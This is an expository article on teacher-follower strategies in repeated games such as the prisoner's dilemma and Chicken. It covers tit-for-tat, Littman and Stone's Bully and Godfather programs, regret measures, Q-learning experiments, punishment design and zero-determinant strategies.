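# Teacher-follower strategies in repeated games: teaching an opponent to cooperate while limiting losses

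## What are teachers and followers, and why might a player need to be both?

In a repeated game, two players face the same decision many times, and each player's result depends on what both choose. Because each can respond to the other's earlier moves, each has some influence on what the other does next. A player using a teacher-follower strategy rewards and punishes the opponent to make cooperation the opponent's most profitable choice. If that doesn't work, the player switches to a backup plan, which is usually to adapt to the opponent. The players may be people, firms or computer programs.

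Some of the early interest came from auctions. Companies that bid for radio licences in the United States may not legally agree on who gets what. A bidder can still answer a rival's encroachment on one licence by driving up the price of another that the rival wants. Littman and Stone, in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, took tacit threats of this kind as their subject and looked for simple programs that could make them and respond to them. They worked with games small enough to fit in a table, in which each of two players chooses between "cooperate" and "defect". Two of those games are the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken:

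| Moves | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 each | 3 each |
| Both defect | 1 each | 1 each |
| One defects, the other cooperates | 5 to the defector, 0 to the cooperator | 3.5 to the defector, 1.5 to the cooperator |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects sit in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both keep silent. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. A driver who swerves (cooperates) loses face if the other doesn't, but if neither swerves, they crash.

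### What the payoffs imply

A stage game is one play of such a table. A repeated game is a long run of the same stage game in which the players see each other's past moves. A strategy for the repeated game is a rule that gives a move, or a probability for each move, after every possible history. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, puts the number of strategies for a five-round prisoner's dilemma at more than two billion.

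A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against a given strategy of the opponent. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the best response is always to defect, which earns 5 instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects. In a single round of Chicken, it is to do the opposite of what the opponent does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. One round of the prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, mutual defection. One round of Chicken has two in which one player defects and the other gives way, and a third in which both choose by tossing a fair coin.

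An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto efficient in either game, because both players prefer mutual cooperation.

A player's security level is the highest average payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. It is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player secures it by defecting, and 1.5 in Chicken, where a player secures it by cooperating. In both games, the opponent can hold a player to this amount by always defecting. This is the harshest punishment it can impose on a player who defends itself sensibly.

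### What threats can support

A repeated game can have equilibria that a single round does not. Suppose that after each round there is a probability $\delta$ of another, and one player of the prisoner's dilemma uses the "grim trigger" strategy, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever. An opponent who always cooperates has an expected total of $3/(1-\delta)$. An opponent who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of $5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperating is at least as good when $\delta \ge 1/2$, so two players who both use the grim trigger are then in equilibrium and cooperate throughout.

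In theory, a known last round removes the incentive to cooperate. Both players will defect in the last round, so neither can influence it by cooperating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that people behave much the same in long games of fixed length as in open-ended ones, except near the end.

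The folk theorem extends the grim-trigger calculation to other games and other outcomes. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2025) states a version in which sufficiently patient players can repeat a pair of moves forever in equilibrium if that pair gives each player a payoff strictly higher than the opponent could hold that player to. In every case, players are kept to the pattern by the threat that anyone who departs from it will gain once and then be punished for long enough to wipe out the gain.

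The theorem allows far too many equilibria. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma Ann cooperates in every round while Bob defects in every third. Ann averages 2 and Bob about 3.67. Both averages exceed 1, so if both players are patient enough, the threat of permanent defection sustains this pattern as well as it sustains equal cooperation. Permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium too. Littman (2012), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, points out that the players may have infinitely many enforceable payoffs to choose from, and *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) treats the lack of any way to select among them as a weakness of the theorem. Rasmusen goes further and argues that saying some behaviour arises in equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game amounts to saying nothing.

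Two strangers who both know the theorem still have to find an equilibrium together. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, observe that picking a good joint plan and playing one's own half of it fails whenever several good plans exist and the partner has picked a different one. Laboratory evidence is consistent with this. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people in prisoner's dilemma experiments. Cooperation was more common where an equilibrium could support it, but that alone did not get most people to cooperate. Cooperation rates were high only where cooperating was a good choice even for someone quite unsure what the other person would do.

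### Two ways to treat an opponent

A follower takes the opponent's behaviour as given, learns it, and plays the best response. A teacher assumes that the opponent will adapt, and chooses moves to influence what the opponent learns. Littman and Stone drew this distinction using the names "leader" and "follower". The word "teacher" comes from *Learning to Teach and Follow in Repeated Games* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2005).

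*If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) gives a small example of how much teaching and following can differ. One player chooses Up or Down, and the other chooses Left or Right. Down gives the first player one point more than Up against either reply. But an opponent who repeatedly sees Down will settle on Left, which gives the first player 2. If the first player sticks to Up, the opponent's best reply is Right, which gives the first player 3 and raises the opponent's payoff from 1 to 2. The first player therefore does better over time by repeating Up, even though Down would give more in any one round. Economists call a player who gains by committing to a move and letting the other adjust a Stackelberg leader.

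The simplest teacher for the prisoner's dilemma is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. An opponent who always cooperates with it averages 3 per round. One who alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 5 and 0 in turn, averaging 2.5, and one who always defects gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round. With the payoffs above, steady cooperation is the best response to tit-for-tat when the chance of a further round is at least two thirds. This threshold is somewhat higher than the grim trigger's because tit-for-tat forgives after one round.

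Tit-for-tat became famous by winning two repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod in the early 1980s. He invited experts to submit programs to the first, and all 63 entrants in the second had seen the first results. Tit-for-tat's reputation has since slipped. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, several re-runs were held in 2004 and 2005, and it came only fourteenth of fifty in the one most like Axelrod's. The winner there, Adaptive Pavlov, played tit-for-tat for six rounds to identify its opponent's type, then switched to a reply suited to that type. No program could have been best against every field, because constant defection does best against opponents who ignore the past, while constant cooperation does best against those who never forgive.

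### When two followers meet

Suppose a follower in the prisoner's dilemma believes that its opponent cooperates with a fixed probability $q$. Cooperating then earns $3q$ on average and defecting earns $1+4q$, so defecting is better by $1+q$ for any $q$. Two such followers therefore both defect, and what each observes confirms its belief. Neither learns that cooperating might have led the other to cooperate, because each assumes that its own actions do not affect the other's behaviour.

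Littman and Stone saw this happen with Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a running estimate of each move's long-run value and usually picks the move with the highest estimate. They ran matches of 30,000 rounds and averaged the payoffs over the last 5,000. Pairs of Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma earned between about 1.16 and 1.20, barely above the payoff for mutual defection (the programs made occasional random moves). Tit-for-tat earned 2.95 against a Q-learner that could remember its own last move.

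In Chicken, the same belief gives an expected payoff of $1.5+1.5q$ for cooperating and $1+2.5q$ for defecting, so a follower defects if it expects cooperation more than half the time and cooperates otherwise. Two followers tend to drift into an equilibrium where one gets 3.5 and the other gets 1.5, and chance decides which player gets more. Most of the Q-learning pairs averaged about 2.5, with wide variation from match to match. Pairs of learners that remembered their last move did better, averaging 2.87, though their cooperation broke down every few dozen rounds and then recovered.

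Many followers have a more formal goal, which is to keep regret low. Regret is the shortfall of what a player earned from a stated benchmark. In the usual version, external regret, the benchmark is the best single move in hindsight against the moves that the opponent actually made:

$$R_T = \max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a,b_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t,b_t),$$

where $u$ is the player's payoff, $a_t$ its move in round $t$ and $b_t$ the opponent's. A low-regret algorithm makes $R_T/T$ shrink towards zero. The catch is in the $b_t$. The formula holds the opponent's moves fixed, as if they would have been the same had the player behaved differently.

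de Farias and Megiddo, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, show what this does in the prisoner's dilemma. Against any fixed list of opposing moves, constant defection is best, so a regret-minimising player learns to defect even against tit-for-tat. With the payoffs above, that player earns about 1 a round and has no regret at all. Two tit-for-tat players earn 3 a round, yet each has regret of 2 a round, because defection against an unbroken run of cooperation would "have paid" 5. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, make the same comparison in their own version of the game, and propose a benchmark that takes in how the opponent would have reacted. Loftin and Oliehoek had earlier used a similar measure, adaptive regret. It compares a player's average payoff with what the best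 alternative strategy would have earned had the player used it from the first round. Judged that way, the constant defector has a great deal to regret.

### When the lessons go wrong

Followers need a teacher, but a player who always teaches can do badly against another teacher who wants a different outcome. In Chicken, a player who is sure that the opponent will adapt has reason to defect until the opponent gives way, then earn 3.5 points a round. Giving way would earn 1.5 points a round and colliding earns 1, so holding out loses half a point each round until the opponent yields and gains 2 points each round afterward. One round after the opponent yields makes up for four collisions. But both players can do this calculation, and if both act on it, they collide and earn 1 point each per round for as long as both hold out.

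Teachers with modest aims do much better. Two tit-for-tat players each get 3 per round in either game, as long as neither makes a mistake. In the prisoner's dilemma, a single accidental defection makes them take turns punishing each other, and their average payoff falls to 2.5 until another accident changes the pattern.

Some opponents never adapt, so punishing them teaches them nothing. Against a player who defects in every round of Chicken, tit-for-tat keeps defecting in reply and earns 1 a round, while a follower would cooperate and earn 1.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat loses nothing by punishing a constant defector after the first round, since defection is the best reply anyway. But against someone who cooperates unconditionally, it earns 3 a round when it could earn 5 by defecting. Crandall and Goodrich found that their own algorithm also did less well than they wanted against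 opponents whose behaviour never changed.

Long-run payoffs per round for each pairing come out roughly as follows.

| Player's role | Against a teacher | Against a follower | Against a fixed player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 3 if both aim at mutual cooperation; 1 in Chicken if both insist on 3.5 | 3 if the follower can connect the punishment with its own moves; up to 3.5 in Chicken | Against constant defection, 1 in either game; against constant cooperation, 3 for tit-for-tat |
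| Follower | 3 if the teacher aims at mutual cooperation; 1.5 in Chicken if it insists on 3.5 | About 1 in the prisoner's dilemma; about 2.5 in Chicken | The most available: 1 or 5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1.5 or 3.5 in Chicken |

A player who knew whether the opponent was a follower would teach followers and follow everyone else. A player who doesn't know would want to start by teaching, check whether it is working, and switch to following if it isn't. Littman and Stone thought it was unclear which role to take against an unknown opponent, and suggested mixing the two according to how the opponent behaves.

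### Three dangers

A player who tries this can come to grief in three ways, and protection against one of them may do nothing about the others.

*Losing while teaching* means earning less during the teaching than a best response would have earned. The size of the loss depends heavily on the game. Against an opponent who always defects, tit-for-tat loses only one point in the prisoner's dilemma, in the first round, but in Chicken it loses half a point in every round after the first.

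*Falling below the security level* means ending with a long-run average lower than the player could have guaranteed without teaching. A short lesson that loses points need not lead to this, because losing one point over a thousand rounds lowers the average by only a thousandth of a point. Teaching that never stops can, as when tit-for-tat plays a constant defector in Chicken and its average falls towards 1, below the guaranteed 1.5. Too much generosity can also do it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a teacher who offers a constant defector a fresh start by cooperating every third round averages two thirds of a point, while always defecting would have guaranteed 1. Against an unconditional cooperator in the same game, tit-for-tat earns 2 points a round less than it could by defecting, but still earns three times its security level.

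*Rewarding a bully* is harder for a player to detect from its own results. In Chicken, a follower who faces an opponent that always defects will cooperate and receive 1.5. This is the best response, has zero external regret, and meets the security level exactly. Meanwhile, the opponent receives 3.5 and has no reason to accept an even split. Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, proves a general result for learning rules that ignore the opponent's payoffs and lead to equilibrium in every game. A player who faces such a rule does better to teach it than to adopt it, and can secure at least what a Stackelberg leader would get, averaged over all games. Low regret doesn't prevent exploitation either. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, cite a repeated auction in which the seller can extract the buyer's entire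 gain because the buyer bids using certain low-regret algorithms.

The prospect of such a reward can also undermine the teaching that comes before it. A teacher in Chicken might answer defection with defection for a hundred rounds, then give up and follow. An opponent who knows this and always defects gets 1 instead of 3 in each of the first hundred rounds, losing 200 points, but gets 3.5 instead of 3 in every round after that. In any match longer than 500 rounds, the opponent earns more points by refusing to learn.

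## How does a player teach an opponent to cooperate?

A teacher has to pick an outcome to aim for and make every alternative pay the opponent less. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a target solution, which is a pair of moves, or a short cycle of pairs, that gives both players more than their security levels.
2. Play one's own part in it.
3. After each round, check whether the opponent played its part.
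4. If it didn't, punish it until the deviation has cost it more than it gained.
5. Go back to the target solution.

The target must give each player at least its security level. If it gave the opponent less, no threat could make the opponent comply, because it would do better to ignore the teacher and defend itself. If it gave the teacher less, the teacher would do better not to teach. Forgiveness matters because most opponents have to discover the rule by breaking it. Grim trigger, which defects forever after one violation, works well enough on an opponent who knows this in advance, but one who doesn't will have nothing left to gain by improving after its first mistake.

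The third step is easy only if both players can see every move. *Repeated games for multiagent systems* (Burkov and Chaib-draa, 2013) surveys what happens when they can't. If each player sees only a private, noisy signal of what the other did, one may punish a deviation that never happened, and the other may not realise that a punishment has begun. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can survive such errors if they are rare enough, but the theory is much less complete than for visible moves.

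### Bully and Godfather

Littman and Stone turned these ideas into two simple programs. Let $M_1(i,j)$ be the teacher's payoff and $M_2(i,j)$ the opponent's when the teacher plays $i$ and the opponent plays $j$. Bully plays the same move in every round:

$$i^*=\arg\max_i M_1(i,j_i^*),\qquad\text{where}\quad j_i^*=\arg\max_j M_2(i,j).$$

Bully finds the opponent's best reply to each of its own moves, then chooses the move that gives it the highest payoff after that reply. If two replies are equally good for the opponent, Bully assumes the opponent will choose the one that is worse for Bully. In Chicken, Bully always defects, because the opponent's best reply is to cooperate, which gives Bully 3.5. It also always defects in the prisoner's dilemma, but can expect a payoff of only 1.

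Godfather needs what Littman and Stone call a targetable pair, a pair of moves that gives each player more than its security level. It plays its half of the pair in the first round and whenever the opponent played the other half in the previous round. Otherwise, it plays whatever holds the opponent to its security level. In the prisoner's dilemma, with mutual cooperation as the target, this strategy is tit-for-tat.

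Stone and Littman's *Leading Best-Response Strategies in Repeated Games* includes a game that shows why a teacher might need threats as well as stubbornness. The opponent has three moves, and each cell gives the teacher's payoff and then the opponent's.

| Teacher's move | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 6, 3 |
| Down | 5, 1 | 2, 5 | 9, 2 |

The opponent's best reply to Up is Right, so Bully plays Up and gets 6. If the opponent's payoff for Up and Left rises from 2 to 4, the best reply to Up becomes Left, which gives Bully only 1. Bully therefore switches to Down, the opponent replies with Middle, and Bully gets 2.

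Godfather can still aim for Up and Right, which gives the teacher 6 and the opponent 3. In the changed game, this is the only cell that gives both players more than their security levels, which are 2 for the teacher and about 2.71 for the opponent. To punish the opponent, the teacher plays Up with probability 4/7 and Down with probability 3/7, which limits the opponent to an average of at most about 2.71, whatever it plays.

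The standard way to find such a punishment is to ignore the teacher's own payoffs, treat the opponent's losses as the teacher's gains, and solve the resulting zero-sum game. In *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (1996), Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that this gives the lowest payoff a punisher can guarantee to inflict. They also noticed that the choice of target affects how much punishment is needed. If two targets have the same total payoff but one leaves the players much more to gain by cheating, the teacher should prefer the other.

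### How long should a punishment last?

Suppose the target gives the opponent $c$ per round, its most profitable deviation gives it $b$ for one round, and it then gets $v$ in each of $n$ rounds of punishment. If it repeats this cycle, it averages $(b+nv)/(n+1)$. The cycle pays less than the target when

$$n>\frac{b-c}{c-v}.$$

The numerator is what the opponent gains by deviating, and the denominator is what it loses in each round of punishment.

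In the prisoner's dilemma, $b=5$, $c=3$ and $v=1$, so a cycle with $n$ rounds of punishment averages $(5+n)/(n+1)$. One round brings this down to 3, which leaves the opponent indifferent between deviating and cooperating. Two rounds bring it down to about 2.33, so a punishment of fixed length must last at least two rounds. In Chicken, one round is enough, because the opponent gains only half a point by deviating and loses a point and a half in each round of punishment.

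Tit-for-tat is an apparent exception to this rule. It can forgive after a single round because the opponent must first cooperate while tit-for-tat is defecting, which earns the opponent 0 in that round instead of 1. Alternating between defection and cooperation therefore averages 2.5. If forgiveness were automatic, an opponent who knew this could defect during the punishment too and average 3.

Making the opponent earn forgiveness doesn't always deter it from deviating. In the changed three-move game, the opponent can play Left and get 4, then play Right during the punishment and get about 2.57. Godfather then forgives it, and it can repeat the cycle for an average of about 3.29, more than the 3 it would get by complying. A fixed punishment would have to last four rounds in this game, because deviating gains the opponent a full point while each round of punishment lowers its payoff by only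 two sevenths of a point. So the rule that Littman and Stone gave for Godfather makes compliance the best reply in the four games they tested, but not in every game.

The chance of another round, $\delta$, matters too. Tit-for-tat's threshold of two thirds comes from comparing steady cooperation, which is worth $3/(1-\delta)$, with alternation, which is worth $5/(1-\delta^2)$ if it starts with defection. With a fixed punishment of $n$ rounds, a deviation gains 2 points now and costs 2 points in each punishment round that the match lasts long enough to reach. Compliance is then at least as good when

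$$\delta+\delta^2+\dots+\delta^n\ge 1.$$

No $\delta$ below 1 satisfies this condition for a single round of punishment. The threshold is about 0.62 for two rounds, about 0.54 for three, and 0.5 for the endless punishment of the grim trigger. Most of the benefit of a longer punishment therefore comes from the second and third rounds. Further rounds mainly increase the losses from mistakes. A teacher can also match the length to the offence, as Crandall and Goodrich's algorithm SPaM does by tracking the opponent's guilt.

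Threats become less effective near a known last round, but a teacher that can commit in advance can also use rewards. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns, 2024) studies a leader that commits to its full strategy before the game begins. Besides threats, the leader uses "treats", which are rounds near the end with especially high payoffs for the follower. The follower loses these rounds if it misbehaves earlier.

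The prisoner's dilemma shows how a treat works. Suppose the teacher commits to cooperate in every round, including the last, as long as the opponent has cooperated in all the rounds before. The opponent will defect in the last round and collect 5. If it defected one round earlier, it would get 5 and then 1, a total of 6, but by waiting it gets 3 and then 5, a total of 8, so it waits. The teacher gets 3 in every round except the last, when it gets nothing. Without the commitment, both players would defect in the last round, and therefore also in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

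### Finding a target and a threat by computer

Godfather as first described needs a single pair of moves that beats both security levels, and some games have none. Suppose mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma paid only 1 each, the same as mutual defection. No single pair of moves would then give both players more than 1. But if they took turns defecting while the other cooperated, they would average 2.5 each. The player whose turn it was to get 0 would be tempted to defect and get 1, but the threat of a long spell of mutual defection would deter this.

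Under Stone and Littman's "Extended Godfather Theorem", every repeated two-player game with a table of payoffs falls into one of three cases. In the first, an equilibrium gives both players at least their security levels without threats. In the second, threats can sustain a single pair of moves that beats both security levels. Otherwise, threats can sustain a fixed sequence that moves between two pairs, and in symmetric games the players alternate between them.

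Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, turned the folk theorem into a practical method. Their algorithm takes the payoff table of a two-player game and returns a pair of strategies that are in equilibrium when the players care about their long-run average payoffs. Each strategy is a small machine with a finite number of states. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. At the time, nobody knew whether a computer could find an equilibrium of a single round that quickly.

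A repeated game is easier to solve than a single round because the algorithm can choose an outcome first and then add threats that give both players a reason to keep to it. In a single round, each player's behaviour has to be a best response to the other's without any threat of later punishment. The algorithm finds the threats by solving two zero-sum games, one for each player, using fast methods that already exist.

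The folk theorem still leaves a choice among targets. In later work on games where each round itself consists of many steps, Littman chose the "egalitarian point", the outcome that makes the smaller of the two players' gains over their security levels as large as possible. In the earlier pattern, where Bob defects every third round and Ann always cooperates, Bob averages about 3.67 and Ann 2. Ann gains only 1 over her security level, while steady cooperation gives both players a gain of 2, so the egalitarian rule picks steady cooperation. Another defensible rule is to maximise the product of the two gains, as in John Nash's bargaining theory. The opponent will share the teacher's target only if it has, or learns, the same idea of fairness.

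The method depends on having only two players. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) showed that finding even an approximate equilibrium of an infinitely repeated three-player game is as hard as finding one for a single round of a two-player game, and computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can do this. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) showed that an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game can be computed in polynomial time if the players can carry private information from round to round and public-key encryption is secure.

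### What the learner has to remember

An equilibrium describes how a fully informed opponent would play. To see how a learning program would play, Littman and Stone matched Bully and Godfather against two Q-learners. One had no memory and kept a single estimate for each move, while the other remembered its own previous move and kept separate estimates for each case. The matches were as long as those between pairs of learners. Littman and Stone again scored only the last 5,000 rounds, and they averaged each result over 100 matches.

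Besides the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, they used two games with the same payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In Deadlock, a lone cooperator gets 2 and a lone defector 0, so cooperating is always better. In Assurance, a lone cooperator gets 0 and a lone defector 2, so each player wants to match the other. The table gives the teacher's average payoff.

| Game | Bully, learner without memory | Bully, learner with memory | Godfather, learner without memory | Godfather, learner with memory |
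|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | 2.950 | 2.950 | 2.808 | 2.805 |
| Assurance | 2.850 | 2.850 | 1.387 | 2.805 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.202 | 1.198 | 1.383 | 2.947 |
| Chicken | 3.375 | 3.374 | 2.849 | 2.948 |

The learners chose at random in 10% of rounds, so they made the wrong move in about 5%. These mistakes explain nearly all of the shortfall where the teaching worked. For example, Bully in Chicken should get 3.5 in 95% of rounds and 1 in the rest, an average of 3.375.

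In the prisoner's dilemma, Godfather succeeded only when the learner had memory. Suppose a learner without memory has been cooperating and defects once. It gets 5, so its estimate for defection rises. Godfather punishes it in the next round, when it has gone back to cooperating. The learner gets 0, so the punishment lowers its estimate for cooperation instead of defection.

A learner that remembers its last move can tell these two situations apart. Its discount factor in the experiment was 0.9, so steady cooperation is worth $3/(1-0.9)=30$. After defecting, its best course is to accept a 0 and return to cooperation, which is worth $0.9\times30=27$. Defecting once is therefore worth $5+0.9\times27=29.3$, slightly less than 30, so the learner learns to keep cooperating. With a discount factor below two thirds, it would have learned to alternate between defecting and cooperating instead.

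Bully can teach a learner that has no memory, because it makes the same move in every round and the learner gets the payoff for each reply in that same round. In Assurance, Bully taught both learners to cooperate, whereas Godfather taught only the one with memory. In the prisoner's dilemma, no constant move can teach cooperation, because defection gives the learner a higher payoff whichever move the teacher repeats.

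In Chicken, Godfather earned 2.849 against the learner without memory, even though that learner shouldn't have been able to recognize the threat. Littman and Stone's preliminary look suggested that such learners cooperate for a while, try defecting, do well at first, then lose by it and go back to cooperating until the effect of those losses fades. Chicken also gives a selfish teacher a reason not to teach cooperation, because Bully earned about 3.37 and Godfather at most 2.95. Godfather's advantage is that two copies of it cooperate, while two copies of Bully crash in every round.

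Littman and Stone point out that if only a learner that can recognise a threat is worth threatening, a learner may benefit from appearing unable to recognise one. In Chicken, for example, an opponent that seems unable to learn may persuade the teacher to back down.

### Teaching with a model of the learner

Brafman and Tennenholtz had earlier studied the problem of a designer who controls some of the programs in a system and wants to influence the others. In their basic set-up, a teacher who knows the game faces a student who sees only its own payoffs, and the teacher cares only about how often the student makes the desired move.

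They first worked out when teaching is possible. If the desired move is better for the student whatever the teacher does, teaching is unnecessary. If it is better against only one of the teacher's moves, the teacher can simply repeat that move, which is Bully's method. If the student's worst payoff from the other move is higher than its best payoff from the desired one, teaching cannot work. The only remaining case, up to relabelling, has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, and they spent most of their effort on it.

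Their prisoner's dilemma gave each player 10 for mutual cooperation and −6 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 13 and the cooperator got −13. Their simplest student, a "blind" Q-learner, kept one payoff estimate for each move and did not observe the teacher's moves. It chose each move with a probability that depended on the estimates and a "temperature" setting. At a high temperature its choices were nearly random, and at a low one it almost always chose the move with the higher estimate.

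If the teacher knows the student's learning rule and starting point, it can track the student's estimates. Teaching then becomes a planning problem, in which the student's estimates are the state and the teacher's moves change them. Brafman and Tennenholtz divided the possible pairs of estimates into about 40,000 states and computed the best policy, which took 12 hours on a workstation of the time. At temperatures of 1 or below, the student cooperated almost all the time. Around 2.5, the success rate fell sharply because the student's moves became too hard to predict.

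A learner without memory can still be taught. The trouble with tit-for-tat is that it punishes defection a round late. A teacher who can predict the student's next move can avoid this delay by making the same move at the same time, so that the student is rewarded for cooperating or punished for defecting in the same round.

Without a model of the student, the teacher has to guess the student's next move. Playing tit-for-tat amounts to guessing that the student will repeat its last move, and it did poorly with the blind learner. A more lenient version that defects only after two defections in a row did better but was still disappointing. Brafman and Tennenholtz had noticed that leaving a defection unpunished is sometimes better than punishing an attempt at cooperation, since a student that learns a low value for cooperation may rarely try it again.

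Two blind learners playing each other reached about 80% cooperation at low temperatures, whereas Littman and Stone's pairs mostly defected. The experiments used different payoffs and ways of exploring, so one shouldn't expect either success rate to carry over to a new setting, but the effect of memory appears in both.

Computing the best policy against a Q-learner that remembered the last pair of moves was infeasible because it would have required about $10^{18}$ states. But tit-for-tat taught this student very well. Cooperation rose with temperature and approached 100% at temperatures above 3. Tit-for-tat was much less successful at very low temperatures, because a student that rarely experiments rarely finds out that the teacher rewards cooperation. When the temperature started high and fell quickly, a second Q-learner was a better teacher than tit-for-tat. Giving the student a longer memory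 made the results worse, because tit-for-tat reacts only to the last round and the student had to spend time learning that earlier rounds were irrelevant.

Brafman and Tennenholtz also derived a rough test for whether tit-for-tat will work. Let the student get $a$ for mutual cooperation, $b$ for cooperating alone, $c$ for defecting alone and $d$ for mutual defection. At the start, it is about equally likely to make either move. Looking one round ahead with discount factor $\gamma$, cooperation should look better when

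$$\gamma\,[(a+c)-(b+d)]>(c+d)-(a+b).$$

The left side measures how much the student gains next round if the teacher cooperates instead of defecting, and the right side measures the immediate temptation to defect. With their main payoffs and $\gamma=0.9$, the left side is 37.8 and the right side is 10. They also tried many other payoff tables. In almost all the tables where the left side was smaller than the right, the student cooperated less than 20% of the time. Where the left side was larger by more than 8 points, the student usually cooperated more than 65% of the time. In between, the test predicted little about how often the student cooperated.

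### What punishing costs the teacher

In the prisoner's dilemma, a teacher can punish without giving up any of its own payoff, because the punishing move is also the most profitable one. In many other games, punishing lowers the teacher's payoff too.

In Brafman and Tennenholtz's example, two robots push a block for 10,000 time steps. Each can push hard or gently, and each would prefer the other to do the hard work. A teacher can easily get the student to push hard by always pushing gently itself, but then at most 10,000 of the 20,000 pushes are hard. Their better teacher pushed gently for a certain number of steps and then switched to pushing hard. The student learned so slowly that, with a well-chosen switching point, it kept pushing hard for most of the match. Two learners playing each other managed only 7,618 hard pushes. The teacher's performance changed abruptly near the best switching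 point.

A punisher can sometimes earn more by punishing than by cooperating. Burkov and Chaib-draa work through an example by the economist Dilip Abreu in which two firms earn 10 each per round by cooperating. If one deviates, it must accept a loss of 4 in the next round and a profit of 3 in every round after that, while the other firm earns 5 and then 15. If the offender resists at any point, the punishment starts again. At a discount factor of 4/7, the offender gains nothing by resisting, and the punisher averages about 10.7, slightly more than it earned by cooperating. The threat is believable because the punisher has no reason to avoid carrying it out.

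Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, look for the cheapest punishment that is still severe enough. A Stackelberg punishment caps the opponent's payoff at some level $\theta$ and, within that limit, makes the teacher's own payoff as high as possible:

$$\max_{\pi} V_T(\pi,B(\pi))\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_O(\pi,B(\pi))\le\theta.$$

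Here $\pi$ is the teacher's strategy, $B(\pi)$ is the opponent's best response to it, and $V_T$ and $V_O$ are the payoffs of the teacher and the opponent. Godfather would use the harshest punishment available, regardless of its own losses. Without a cap, the formula gives the ordinary Stackelberg leader, who maximizes its own payoff.

Their application was a self-driving car that meets a human driver at a one-lane bridge. A car that always backs off to avoid a collision gives people an incentive to force their way across. The harshest punishment would be to block the bridge forever, but that would hurt both sides. Cooper and colleagues had people play an online version of 20 rounds. A player earned 13 cents per crossing, minus a cent for every two seconds it took. When a player pushed in out of turn, the car still gave way, but in the next round it drove onto the bridge and blocked the way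 for about 18 seconds, so the player could earn no more than 2 cents. It then obeyed the right of way again.

Of the 31 people who pushed in at least once against the punishing car, 14 never did it again and 17 did. All 16 of the comparable people who faced a car that never punished did it again (p = 0.0016). One participant said in a survey that a single punishment was enough to show that any gain from pushing in was "quickly lost in the next round". The punishing car also honked to signal retaliation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the horn from that of the delay. According to Cooper and colleagues, when the car didn't honk, people didn't understand why it was behaving that way.

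### Fixing the relation between the two payoffs

Unlike Godfather, which defends one particular outcome, another kind of teacher ties its own average payoff to the opponent's by a fixed formula and lets the opponent discover which behaviour gives it the highest payoff under that formula. The physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that this is possible in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and called the strategies "zero-determinant" after a step in their proof.

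Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, give the general form. Write $\pi_X$ for the average payoff of a player X and $\pi_Y$ for that of its opponent Y. If the game has no end and players care about long-run averages, X can choose three constants $r$, $s$ and $k$ and enforce

$$r\,\pi_X+s\,\pi_Y=k.$$

The equation holds whatever Y does, although not every choice of constants is possible.

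An extortionate strategy enforces $\pi_X-1=\chi(\pi_Y-1)$ with $\chi$ greater than 1, where 1 is the payoff for mutual defection. For $\chi=3$, one such strategy depends only on the last round. X cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after X alone cooperated, 7/26 after X alone defected, and 0 after mutual defection. If Y always defects, both players end up with 1. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, and the average payoffs are about 3.73 for X and 1.91 for Y.

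Y can earn at most 1.91 against this strategy, and only by cooperating fully. Any learner that adjusts its behaviour to raise its own payoff will therefore tend towards full cooperation, and each point it gains brings X three. With larger values of $\chi$, X's payoff can approach 4.33, but Y's then approaches 1, leaving Y with less and less reason to cooperate.

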